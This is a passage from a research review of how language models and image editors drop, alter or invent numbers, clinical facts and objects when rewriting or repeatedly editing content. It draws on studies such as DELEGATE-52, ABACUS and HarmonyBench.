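The losses in this table are probably too high. Two researchers checked the 191 facts that Gemini had marked as missing from Llama's edits and confirmed that 139 were missing. The edited replies expressed the other 52 in different words. Counting only the confirmed losses reduces Llama's loss from 20% to 15%. The researchers did not look for losses that Gemini had overlooked, and any such losses would raise the figure. Gemini also graded its own edits, so its lead over the other models deserves some caution.

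Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, gave a much stricter instruction, and the results depended on how the source was written. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite first retold 1,000 cases from a set of medical exam questions in three voices: a clinician's, that of a patient under financial strain, and that of a patient who describes illness through family, tradition and metaphor. Twelve fairly small open models then rewrote these accounts as concise clinical case descriptions. Their instructions were to keep "every number", such as vital signs, lab values, doses and durations, and to drop emotions, money worries and metaphors.

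A judge model compared 3,600 of the rewrites with their sources. The rewrites kept 96% of the clinical facts when the source was already in a clinician's voice, 84% when the patient wrote about financial strain, and 81% when the patient used metaphor and tradition.

The models and the instruction were the same in all three cases, so the difference must come from the sources. One likely cause is that facts are harder to recognise in unusual wording. In one case about dementia, the clinical version gives a memory test score of 26/30. In the third voice, the patient's "inner focus, when measured on the score of thirty, is at twenty-six". A model has to recognise this as a test result before it can keep it. The patients' accounts were also more than twice as long as the clinical ones and contained extra details, so there was more to lose.

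Filling in a fixed set of fields instead of writing prose did not help the same models, which kept only 80%, 73% and 72% of the facts. The form had no fields for home remedies or exposure to hazards, so a more complete form might have worked better.

### Figures and advice that the source never contained

In both medical studies, the models also added facts. Between 9% and 25% of the facts in the empathetic replies had no support in the doctor's original. The researchers who checked Llama's edits confirmed 84% of the additions that Gemini had flagged, so Gemini's flags were more reliable for additions than for losses.

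Two urologists then read Llama's 163 edited replies without seeing the automatic results. They found possible fabrications or medical inaccuracies in 32 of them, about one in five. The most common problem, in 13 replies, was a recommendation for follow-up care that the doctor had not made. In others, Llama added speculation about the patient's condition, unrequested advice, or reassurance that the original did not justify. A patient might well act on these additions, since they appear to come from the doctor.

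The models added the most to short replies. For originals under 200 characters, Gemini's edited versions contained on average 1.45 times as many facts as the original, and Qwen's contained 1.9 times as many. For originals over 600 characters, the ratio was close to 1. The original supported 88% of the facts in Mistral's versions of long replies, but only 65% in its versions of short ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models treat a brief reply as incomplete and fill in the missing context.

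Stronger wording in the request had a similar effect. When Luo and colleagues asked Gemini for "high" empathy instead of ordinary empathy, fact precision fell from 0.91 to 0.80, and with "extreme" empathy it fell to 0.78. Recall stayed stable, so all three versions would have scored about equally on a check that measures only recall, as in the PNAS study.

Singh and colleagues used fixed rules to look for invented numbers in 33,000 rewrites from 11 of their 12 models, leaving out one that could not reliably produce usable case descriptions. They had instructed the models not to "add, infer or interpret anything", but 34% of the rewrites of patients' accounts gave the patient's age as a number that was not in the account. Half of these ages were wrong by eight years or more.

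The models also added vital signs, lab values and doses that were not in the source text. They added at least one such value in 29% of the rewrites based on the accounts of financial strain, 19% of those based on the metaphorical accounts and 8% of those based on the clinical ones. The rate ranged from 5% of patients' accounts for Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Ministral 8B.

The target format helps to explain these inventions. A clinical case description normally opens with the patient's exact age and then lists the vital signs. About half of the patients' accounts gave no age in digits, and the models often filled the gap. They also added stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies". A requested style can thus lead a model to add figures, and asking for a "professional" sales report or lab summary might well have the same effect.

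The models may also have memorized some of the invented values. About 12% matched the original exam case, which is public and may have been in the models' training data. Some of those matches could be coincidence, because values such as a normal temperature are the same in most cases.

The rewrites still helped on balance. Models answered the exam question correctly in 3.9 percentage points more of the patient-voice cases when they read a rewrite instead of the patient's own account. But each medically relevant addition in a rewrite lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point.

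In the first step of the same study, a check for missing facts let additions through. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite retold the exam cases as patients' accounts, a separate model checked that every original fact was still there, and the program regenerated any retelling that failed. Three doctors later read 300 of the finished texts and reported no missing or altered facts. Yet between 79% and 94% of the retellings in a patient's voice, depending on which of three models judged them, contained at least one new detail that could affect diagnosis or treatment. The prompts also asked for 10% to 25% more words than the original, but the average text came out about twice as long.

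### Why the losses differ

The four studies differ in so many ways that their headline figures don't form a ranking.

| Study | Instruction about facts | Pressure to shorten | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakajima and Mizuno | None | Key points first, then a limit of 250 words | Numerals that reappear exactly |
| Priest | Change no facts, amounts or dates | None | Rewrites with at least one difference |
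| Luo and colleagues | Preserve the original meaning | None | Medical facts that survive in any wording |
| Singh and colleagues | Keep every number and add nothing | "Concise" | Clinical facts that survive in any wording |

Counting errors by document rather than by number can make the same model look worse. Suppose each text contains two dollar amounts and a model changes 5% of the amounts at random. Numeral recall is then 0.95, but nearly 10% of the texts contain an error (1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.098). The 0.3% in the complaint study is a per-document rate, so it is impressive even beside a high recall score, though some complaints may have had no amounts to change.

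The gap between the abstracts and the complaints probably arose because the model could choose which findings to mention in the abstracts but was told to keep them all in the complaints. No one ran both instructions on the same texts, so this remains an inference. Luo and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they wrote a second, stricter prompt for their empathy edits. They told the model not to add medical facts, advice or warnings, and to keep the length roughly the same. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, fact recall rose from 0.95 to 0.99 and precision from 0.89 to 0.93. That test covered only the 14 questions that a doctor could answer from general medical knowledge, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

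The small models in the patient study had instructions at least as strict as Priest's, but they lost many facts and invented others. Their task was harder because they had to convert rambling personal accounts into a technical format and decide what counted as clinical. An instruction to keep every number seems to work best when the new text can follow the old one closely.

A number's role in the text may also affect whether it survives. A complaint usually makes little sense without the disputed sum, but an abstract can often do without a sample size. The punctuation counts from the abstract study hint at this. Of the 40 rewrites by Llama 4 Maverick that the two readers examined, 25 had fewer parentheses than the original, as did 16 of the 40 by GPT-5. Scientists often put sample sizes and test statistics in parentheses, but Nakajima and Mizuno did not check whether those were the numerals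 that disappeared. Testing the idea would require labeling each number in a set of texts as central or incidental before the models rewrote them.

Newer models do not reliably preserve more of a text's details. Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the abstract study, kept the most numerals. But GPT-5.6 Terra, from June 2026, kept the fewest capitalised terms, which stand in for names and technical vocabulary, with an average of 0.704. Qwen2.5, from September 2024, kept the most, with 0.870. An old model given strict instructions also did very well on the complaints. For someone who needs the figures intact, the wording of the request is probably worth considering before the choice of model.

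### Polishing and proofreading

Two public benchmarks cover recent models and come closer to everyday editing, but neither reports what happens to numbers.

NC-Bench's *Text Editing* ranks 200 models on 18 editing scenarios and scores each for "preservation". The average score is 95.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 98.9% with reasoning on, and GPT-6 Sol scores 98.8% without it. GPT-4o-mini, which rewrote the complaints, scores about 87% and ranks near the bottom for text editing overall. If the benchmark is a fair guide, a current model would make fewer changes to those complaints. But the leaderboard doesn't define preservation, so losing a number may lower the score no more than losing a heading.

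A model can also get a high preservation score by failing to make the edit. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scores 94% for preservation but only 41% for transformation, a separate score on the same leaderboard. GPT-6.1 Sol, at its medium reasoning setting, scores higher for transformation (98%) than for preservation (93%), and its preservation score is below the average for all 200 models. With so few scenarios, differences of a point or two mean little, but the gaps between each model's two scores are larger than that.

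Revise's *Which LLM is the best proofreader?* (2026) describes ErrataBench, a benchmark the company last updated in August 2026. It tests 110 model variants on passages from literature, law and technical manuals. Each passage has inserted errors, such as misspellings and wrong verb forms, which the model is asked to correct "while preserving meaning and details". The models make patch edits, replacing either a string or a whole paragraph.

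The main score is the share of inserted errors that a model fixes. A wrong correction of one of those errors counts against the model, but none of the published measures covers damage to text that was already correct. A model could fix every spelling mistake in a contract, change the notice period from 30 days to 60, and still get full marks. Revise could measure this damage without much work because it has the original text of every passage. A perfectly proofread passage should match the original, apart from acceptable alternative corrections. Any other new difference is damage, and a program could list the differences that involve numbers.

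Data for a direct test of polishing may already exist. To see whether their results on AI-text detectors depended on the prompt, Nakajima and Mizuno also had all 23 models rewrite 500 of the abstracts with two simpler requests, "Rewrite this paragraph in an academic language" and "Improve the clarity and coherence of my writing". Both are close to what people type into a chatbot, although the 250-word limit and the instruction about general readers still applied. The models also worked directly from the original abstracts instead of from lists of key points. This produced about 23,000 rewrites by models released up to August 2026. The paper gives only detection results for them, but the rule that extracts numerals could be applied to all of them with almost no effort. Comparing the results with those for the same 500 abstracts under the original procedure would show how much of the loss of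 numerals came from going through key points.

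## How errors build up over repeated edits

People often have a model edit the same document many times. They might ask for a warmer tone, then a shorter opening, then a version for the website. Each edit starts from the previous output, so a dose that changes in the second version will usually still be wrong in the tenth.

Laban and colleagues designed their DELEGATE-52 benchmark to measure how errors accumulate over repeated edits. After 20 edits, the three best models they tested had lost an average of 25% of a document's content. But those edits restructured the documents, which is harder than restyling them, so the loss from style edits alone is probably smaller.

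### Edits that can be undone

DELEGATE-52 has 310 work environments, about six for each of its 52 professional domains. Each environment contains a real document, 5 to 10 editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require. The documents run to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and 1,000 of them make roughly 750 English words.)

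Every task is a pair of instructions, an edit and its inverse. One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one task, the model has to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them again in date order. In another, it has to convert the amounts to euros and back. When an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of a document's sections, the model also has to record that information in a separate file.

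An edit followed by its inverse is a round trip, and a model that makes no mistakes will return the original document. This removes the need for a correct answer to each edit, because the researchers can compare the final document with the one they started from. If s is the original and ŝₙ is the document after n round trips, the reconstruction score after k edits is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝₙ), where n = k/2.

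Here sim is the field-by-field comparison that Laban and colleagues built for each domain, and it equals 100% when the two documents match. The main experiment chained ten round trips, or 20 edits. Each edit ran in a new session, so the model could not look back at the original when undoing an edit. Most environments had fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks were repeated.

A model could get a perfect score by returning every document unchanged. To check whether this happened, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 of the edits. The models had followed the instruction at least partly in 93.8% of them, so low scores mostly reflect failed attempts. In 16.7%, they had followed it only partly. Partial edits are easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

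The benchmark leaves out requests such as "improve the writing style", because no instruction could turn the new version back into the exact original. In a separate test of single round trips, GPT 5.2 did worse on tasks that involved splitting, merging or classifying content, and better on local changes. Restyling is closer to the local changes, but the correlations between type of task and performance were very weak (0.08 at most).

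### Scores after one round trip and after ten

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. These six show the range:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

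After 20 edits, the 19 models averaged about 50%. Results from a short test can be a poor predictor of results from a longer one. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after the first round trip but finished nearly 16 points apart.

The losses slow as the edits continue. When Laban and colleagues extended the chain to 100 edits for four models, GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7% and GPT 4.1 to 33.3%, and neither had levelled off.

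### Why the losses slow down

Suppose that every round trip preserves the same share r of whatever the previous one left. The score after n round trips is then rⁿ. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, r is 0.968, which gives

0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.72.

The model scored 80.9%, above the predicted 72%. The same calculation gives 55% for Claude 4.6 Opus, which scored 73.1%, and 56% for GPT 5.4, which scored 71.5%.

The repeated tasks explain part of the gap. In a smaller experiment with one document per domain, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 make the same edit and undo it ten times. Its score fell from 94.0% after the first round trip to 87.1% after the tenth. When it rotated through different tasks on the same documents, its score fell from 94.7% to 66.9%. Most of the loss therefore came from new kinds of edit, and the later round trips in the main experiment contained fewer of them.

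Some documents also lose content more easily than others, which slows the decline in the average. If half the documents always survive intact and the other half keep 93.6% of their content each time, the average is 96.8% after one round trip, as it was for Gemini, and 76% after ten. If nine documents in ten always survive intact and the tenth keeps only 68% each time, the average is also 96.8% after one round trip, but 90% after ten. Gemini's result lies between these two invented cases. It kept at least 98% of the content in 11 of the 52 domains, so some documents clearly were much safer than others.

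### Rare but large failures

Most of the loss came from a few bad round trips. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points. These failures accounted for 81% of the total loss for GPT 5.4, 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, and up to 97% for the weakest model.

Rare failures alone would not make the average fall more slowly than the formula predicts. Suppose each round trip has a 10% chance of destroying 32% of what remains and otherwise does no harm. The average is again 96.8% after one round trip and 72% after ten. But after those ten round trips, 35% of the documents would be perfect, and the rest would have lost about a third of their content or more.

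The real results were similarly uneven. About 62% of Gemini's runs got through all 20 edits without a critical failure. Its final score of 80.9% is therefore an average of many documents in good condition and some in very bad condition.

Critical failures also became less frequent than a constant risk would imply. They occurred in 6.5% of Gemini's first round trips, and at that rate 49% of its runs would have had one by the end. Repeated tasks and differences between documents could again explain why fewer did.

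Better models differed from weaker ones mainly in having fewer of these large failures. The smaller drops totaled 3 to 8 points per run for every model. That comparison makes the weaker models look slightly better than they are, because their documents had less content left to lose.

This pattern makes early spot checks unreliable. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 14% of its runs, and at least one by the tenth in 55%. Someone who carefully reads only the first two versions would often miss the failure. Checking after every edit is more likely to catch it, and a sudden loss of 10 points should be easier to detect than a slow drift.

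### Missing content and wrong content

How easy a failure is to notice depends on whether the model deleted content or changed it. In 38 of the domains, Laban and colleagues could separate the two by counting elements such as ledger entries or ingredients. They treated any fall in the count as deletion and the rest of the lost score as corruption, meaning content that was still there but wrong. If a ledger of 100 entries came back with 90 and scored 70%, 10 points of the 30-point loss would be deletion and 20 would be corruption.

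Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, the two weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Counting entries misses a deletion when the model also invents an entry, because the total stays the same. When the researchers labelled individual failures by type in a second analysis, the gap between models was smaller. Deletion made up 28% of the failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43% for GPT 4o.

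Both analyses suggest that the damage done by the better models is harder to see. An accountant may notice that a ledger is ten lines shorter, but a ledger of the right length looks fine even if some amounts have changed. Comparing numerals can catch many of these changes, but comparing word counts would miss them.

### Length, spare files and format

Laban and colleagues shortened five documents to several lengths and had GPT 5.4 perform the same tasks on each version. Longer versions lost more, and the gap grew with each round trip.

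| Document length | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after the first round trip and 3.6 points after the tenth. The individual scores are noisy because there were only five documents at each length. For example, the 6,000-token versions scored 98.7% after the first round trip, higher than the 1,000-token versions.

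Irrelevant files had a similar effect. In the main experiment, the model received related but unnecessary files along with the document, and together these were usually longer than the document. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20, to 77.8%. GPT 5.2 and GPT 5.1 gained 8.4 and 6.5 points by the end. GPT 4.1 gained less than 3 and did slightly worse without the files at some of the earlier stages. Most of these models would therefore do better if given only the document they have to edit.

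The type of document also mattered. Python code stayed almost intact, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98% after 20 edits. It was the only domain in which most of the models reached 98%. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later clarification by the research team, puts the average loss for Python at less than 1%.

Document structure may help explain this. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, documents with a lot of repeated structure lost less than average, and those written mostly in ordinary prose lost more. Laban and colleagues note that models tend to do best in fields like programming, where software can check the answers during training. Documents with a higher share of numbers also lost slightly less, but this doesn't mean that numbers are safer than words within a given document. Files full of numbers tend to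 have a regular structure, which may be what protects them, and a dose in a friendly patient leaflet doesn't have that structure around it.

### Tools, production systems and newer models

In the main experiment, the models had to write out every changed file in full. Laban and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models a basic harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. These models could read, write and delete files and run Python code, so in principle they could change a few lines and leave the rest alone.

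All four models did worse with the tools. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 68.3% with them and 71.5% without, while GPT 4.1 scored 40.4% with them and 49.5% without. The average drop was about 6 points. This drop is surprising because the tools let the models skip irrelevant files, and they opened only about a fifth of those files.

One explanation is that the models seldom used the tools to make small changes. GPT 4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits and mostly rewrote the whole file instead, while GPT 5.4 used code for 45%. The models also had to process two to five times as much text as before, and long inputs tend to make them less accurate. The harness had no command for replacing a single passage, so the experiment doesn't fairly test patch edits.

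Microsoft later described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and said its simplified harness does not represent production systems. It said those systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks, specialised tools and human oversight. That is plausible, especially since many of the failures are large, but Microsoft gives no measurements of how much this helps. The experiment is still relevant to people who paste a document into a chatbot and ask for one change after another, because they have few of these safeguards.

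The newest model in the experiment was GPT 5.4, from March 2026. The version of GPT 4o that scored 14.7% was only 16 months older, so models released after GPT 5.4 probably score above 71.5%, but they may not have solved the problem. *DocOps* (2026), a July benchmark of 210 document-editing tasks, tested models in several harnesses. Performance still fell substantially when the tasks required models to track more steps and preserve file structure. These tasks differ from those in DELEGATE-52, so the results do not show how much the earlier scores have improved.

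### Rewording the same text again and again

Repeated paraphrasing is closer to what people do when they polish a text, but the evidence about it is more limited. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times, each time working from its previous output. After every round, the researchers trained prediction software on the rephrased notes. The software predicted hospital readmissions about as well after five rounds as at the start, but it got worse at assigning diagnosis codes, sometimes by a large margin, because the notes had lost fine clinical details.

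The notes kept the general picture of a patient but lost the details. The decline was gradual, unlike the sudden failures in DELEGATE-52, but an average over many notes would look gradual even if individual notes had lost their details all at once. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes small changes in wording and fact building up in a similar way, mainly in texts that models translated back and forth between languages.

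*CHASE* (2026) reports an error rate per rewrite. One model rewrote documents to rank higher in search results, and a second model compared 3,472 of the rewrites with the versions they came from. The second model passed 93.0% of them and found fabricated content in 3.4%. At that rate, the chance of at least one fabrication over five rewrites would be 1 − 0.966⁵, or about 16%. This assumes that the risks are independent, and rewriting for search ranking encourages embellishment more than fixing the tone does.

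None of these results is a count of numbers. The figures for single rewrites give a rough idea of the range:

- Priest's model changed a dollar amount in 0.3% of the complaints it restyled. Ten such rewrites in a row would leave the amounts intact in about 97% of complaints (0.997¹⁰).
- The best model in Nakajima and Mizuno's study kept about 86% of the numerals in abstracts it rebuilt from key points. Ten rounds at that rate would leave only 22% (0.86¹⁰).

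The second figure is almost certainly too pessimistic. A model that rebuilds an abstract probably drops the incidental numbers first and keeps the central ones, so the losses should slow, as they did in DELEGATE-52. A researcher could easily test this by asking a model to polish the same abstracts ten times and extracting the numerals after each round.

Editors should compare the numbers from each round with the original text, because small changes can add up even when each one looks acceptable. Suppose that 34.6% becomes 35%, then "about a third", then 33%. Each step is a reasonable rounding of the one before, but the final figure is wrong, and readers can't tell that it came from an approximation because it looks precise.

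### Photographs

Laban and colleagues also ran the round-trip test on six photographs with nine image models. The tasks included recolouring foliage, adding rain, replacing chicken with salmon and repainting a picture in the style of Van Gogh. The prompt included an instruction to change as little else as possible.

The scores were far lower than for text. After a single round trip, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Image, scored 63.2%. After ten, the three best models, all from Google, scored between 28% and 30%. Gemini 3 Pro Image had already dropped to 28.5% after four round trips and stayed at about that level.

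These scores are not comparable with the ones for documents. Half of the image score measures structural similarity, a quarter compares the overall colours and a quarter compares individual pixels. A slightly blurred copy scores between 87% and 97%, and a copy without colour scores between 60% and 80%. A score of 30% therefore means the picture has changed a great deal.

However, even a perfect editor could not have scored 100% on the photographs. Once a model has replaced the chicken with salmon, the new picture no longer shows exactly what the chicken looked like, and the model cannot see earlier versions when it makes the next edit. The text tasks avoided this problem by having the model save whatever it would need later. Part of the loss in the photographs therefore comes from the test's design, and Laban and colleagues do not estimate how much.

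The score is also a poor measure of the invariants that matter most in a picture. If a model removes one small window from a street scene and changes nothing else, the score stays almost the same.

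## Object counts and dimensions in edited images

A check can catch a missing window in a restyled street scene only if it finds the objects in both pictures and compares them one by one. In *ABACUS*, Lassoued, Loesch and Audigier (2026) built such a check and ran it on seven image editors. The best editor produced exactly the requested number of objects in 43% of its edits, and all seven often damaged objects they were told to leave alone.

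Those edits added, removed or changed objects, so they are only indirect evidence about restyling. *IMAGHarmony* (Shen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on style edits. It reports that older editors kept the right count in 31% to 91% of cases. Researchers have measured dimensions much less often than counts.

### Why an editor can change a count

According to *Can Nano Banana 2 Replace Traditional Image Restoration Models?* (2026), general-purpose image editors edit by conditional generation, so they draw a new picture instead of altering the old one.

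Nothing in this process stores the number of windows or the width of a door. During training, a diffusion model learns to predict the noise ε, and its error is an average over the whole picture:

loss = average of (ε − predicted ε)².

A mistake in one small patch adds little to this average, whether it blurs some brickwork, removes a window or makes a door slightly too narrow.

The result also depends partly on chance. Shen and colleagues note that the same instruction can produce different layouts from different starting noise. An editing model might therefore keep all six dogs in a photograph on one run and lose one on the next.

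### How ABACUS checks a count

The benchmark has 10,944 instructions for 3,845 photographs of everyday scenes. A typical instruction is "add three boats" or "remove two cars", and the requested number, K, ranges from 1 to 15. Each prompt also requires the editor to preserve the rest of the scene. For additions, the editor is told to "keep everything else exactly as-is" and not to alter, move or remove existing objects.

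For an addition, the check has four steps:

1. A segmentation model called SAM 3 outlines every object of the named category in both pictures.
2. A program matches the objects in the source to those in the edited picture, one to one. Unmatched objects in the source have disappeared, and unmatched objects in the edited picture may be new.
3. The program erases the matched objects from the edited picture, using a method that cannot invent anything. Two object detectors then examine what is left, and a new object normally counts only if both of them find it.
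4. The program calculates three scores and multiplies them.

In the second step, each possible pair of objects gets a score. In simplified form,

s = max(overlap × size ratio, shape similarity).

The overlap is the area the two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. The size ratio lowers the score when the edited object is larger than the source object, and shape similarity counts only when the two objects are close together. This lets the program recognise a sheep that has moved slightly or changed its outline. It then picks the set of pairs with the highest total score.

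In the third step, if the detectors don't confirm a possible new object, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, checks whether the object belongs to the right category. Only 6.4% of objects need this check, and the model is never used for counting.

The first of the three scores is count fidelity. If the editor adds d objects when the instruction asked for K, then

CF = 2 × min(d, K) / (d + K).

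This equals 1 when the number is exactly right, and it falls when the editor adds too many or too few. The second score, conservation, is the share of existing objects of the same category that survived:

OC = 1 − (objects lost / objects in the source).

The third, scene consistency (SC), covers the background. It is the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), of two measures, one of how far the background has shifted and one of how much its colours, lighting and textures have changed. SC stays low if either measure is low.

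Suppose a photograph shows five sheep and the instruction is to add three. The editor adds four, but one of the original sheep disappears. The new picture has eight sheep, which is the total the user wanted, so a simple count would pass it. ABACUS gives

CF = 2 × 3 / (4 + 3) ≈ 0.86 and OC = 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

If the two background measures are 0.95 and 0.85, then SC ≈ 0.90, and the final score is 0.86 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.62.

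Multiplying the scores also prevents an editor that does nothing from scoring well. An editor that returns the photograph unchanged gets 0 for count fidelity and 1 for each of the other two scores. Its product is 0, whereas its average would be 0.667, close to the best real editor's 0.684.

### How often the counters agree with people

Lassoued and colleagues had people count the objects in 600 edited pictures, then compared those counts with three automatic ones. The figures below are the share of pictures in which the automatic count exactly matched the human one.

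| Counter | Easy scenes | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABACUS | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Vision-language model (Qwen3.6-27B) | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Single detector (Grounding-DINO) | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Two annotators working separately gave the same count for 92% of the pictures and 85% of the hard ones, so ABACUS is about ten points below the level a second person would reach.

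Most of the program's advantage comes from matching the objects one to one. Without that step, agreement with people fell from 0.82 to 0.36, because the program counted slightly shifted objects again as new ones. With one detector instead of two, agreement fell to 0.71.

The vision-language model's errors also depended on which editor had made the picture. On a shared set of 200 photographs, it agreed with people 54% of the time for the best editor and 37% for the worst, while ABACUS agreed with them 79% to 83% of the time. Lassoued and colleagues tested only one vision-language model, and others may count better. Anyone who plans to use one as a judge should still test it first on pictures they have counted themselves, including some bad edits.

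### What the editors did to existing objects

The seven editors all date from 2025, although Lassoued and colleagues ran the commercial ones in June and August 2026.

| Editor | Exact count | Count fidelity | Conservation | Scene consistency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.0 | 43% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 41% | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 38% | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
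| Qwen-Image-Edit | 21% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 19% | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Step1X-Edit | 13% | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| BAGEL | 9% | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

The differences between the top three are within the margin of error. All the editors did worse in crowded scenes. Seedream's score for additions fell from 0.55 in easy scenes to 0.28 in hard ones.

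Conservation is the column most relevant to restyling, but it measures something different for each type of edit. For additions, it measures how many existing objects remain. For removals, it penalises unrequested new objects. For changes, it penalises editors that delete an object in one place and paint its replacement elsewhere.

Lassoued and colleagues report each kind of edit separately. For additions, weighting their easy, medium and hard results by the number of edits gives an average conservation of 0.72 for Seedream, 0.71 for the Gemini model and GPT-Image-1, and 0.54 for BAGEL. So when the best editor, Seedream, added sheep to a field, it lost or overwrote more than a quarter of the existing sheep on average.

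That average heavily weights photographs with few objects, since losing the only dog in a picture scores 0. Some of the losses may also be matching errors. The check matched human judgments 97% of the time on whether the original objects remained, but only 90% when kept and lost objects were given equal weight.

Restyling a picture might do less harm than adding objects to it, because the editor doesn't have to fit new objects among the old ones. But it might do more, because the editor has to redraw every object. ABACUS can't show which effect is larger.

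Newer editors probably preserve more of the source image. *MIEScore* (August 2026), a benchmark for edits that combine several source pictures, found that GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Wan2.7-Image preserved important attributes of the sources most consistently. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (October 2026) covers even newer models, such as GPT-Image-2.5 Flare. Neither benchmark tests whether the number of objects stays the same.

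### Why similarity scores are a poor substitute

Most benchmarks measure preservation by comparing the appearance of the areas that should not change. *GIE-Bench* (Qian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) masked out the object to be edited and compared the rest of the picture with the source. GPT-Image-1 carried out 85% of the instructions, far more than any other model tested, but its structural similarity outside the mask was 0.57, where 1 means identical. MagicBrush, an older editor, carried out 48% of the instructions and scored 0.87 for similarity.

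A low similarity score could result from a missing chair or a slight change in the texture of the whole wall, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the objects are intact. In *I2I-Bench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), BAGEL preserved unedited regions better than the eight other editors, with a similarity of 0.938. But it came last in ABACUS, even for scene consistency.

The two benchmarks use different photographs, instructions and measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other. *I2I-Bench* compares features from a vision model. These features reflect the general content of a region, so they may barely change when one of many similar objects disappears. Text embeddings may also barely change when a digit is changed.

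### Counts in style edits

Shen and colleagues tested style edits directly with their benchmark, HarmonyBench, which has 2,000 picture-instruction pairs covering three kinds of edit. Class edits turn one kind of object into another, such as tigers into lions. Scene edits change the background, and style edits change the look of the whole picture, for example to "cyberpunk style". In all three, the number of objects and their rough positions should stay the same.

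For some of the editors, the table gives the share of pictures with the right count. The last column gives a score out of 100 for how closely the positions of the objects matched the source.

| Editor | Right count, style edits | Right count, class edits | Layout score, style edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 30.6% | 35.5% | 43.6 |
| Emu-3 | 45.1% | 51.9% | 31.2 |
| LEDITS++ | 77.9% | 48.4% | 63.9 |
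| AnyEdit | 85.9% | 74.5% | 81.4 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 89.1% | 66.7% | 78.2 |
| MagicBrush | 90.8% | 70.3% | 76.7 |
| IMAGHarmony | 91.4% | 80.7% | 90.2 |

Models built specifically for editing changed the object count less often in style edits than in class edits, by 11 to 30 points. That is encouraging for restyling, since a class edit such as turning tigers into lions means redrawing each animal, while a style edit can leave the outlines much as they were. Show-o and Emu-3, general models for both understanding and generating pictures, did badly on both kinds of edit.

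Shen and colleagues developed IMAGHarmony, and they also built the benchmark and chose the competitors. In style edits, it beats MagicBrush by only 0.6 points on counts, but by much more on layout. It also takes a short text such as "six dogs" along with the picture, which helps with counting but requires the user to know the right number before making the edit.

An editor can also keep the count by barely changing the picture. Shen and colleagues show examples in which some competing editors left the picture essentially unedited, but they don't report how often this happened, so some of the high counts may come from failed edits.

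#### Can one detector count the objects?

Shen and colleagues counted objects with a single detector, YOLO-World, and report that it agreed with people more than 95% of the time on a sample. The single detector in the ABACUS study agreed only 28% of the time. The two studies used different detectors, and the pictures probably matter too. HarmonyBench mostly involves counting one clear group of objects, and it used YOLO-World to help select the source pictures, which would favour scenes that detector can count. The ABACUS pictures include crowded scenes with partly hidden objects.

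A detector that works on photographs may miss a dog in a watercolour, and Shen and colleagues don't give a separate agreement figure for style edits. If the detector is wrong about 5% of the time, its mistakes could account for more than half of the 9% of IMAGHarmony's style edits that appear to have the wrong count. The true share of wrong counts could also be higher than 9%, since the detector can miss an extra object.

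The number of objects also matters. Across all three kinds of edit, MagicBrush kept the count in 89% of pictures with one to three objects and in 78% of those with more than nine. IMAGHarmony kept it in about 89% of pictures in both groups. A façade with forty windows would be much harder than most of these pictures.

#### Adapting the ABACUS check

The ABACUS matching step could provide a stricter test of style edits, but its scoring would have to change. Scene consistency penalises new colours and textures, which are exactly what a style edit should produce. Count fidelity has no meaning when the instruction asks for no new objects. What remains is the matching itself, which gives two shares like those for numerals in text:

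recall = matched objects / objects in the source

precision = matched objects / objects in the edited picture.

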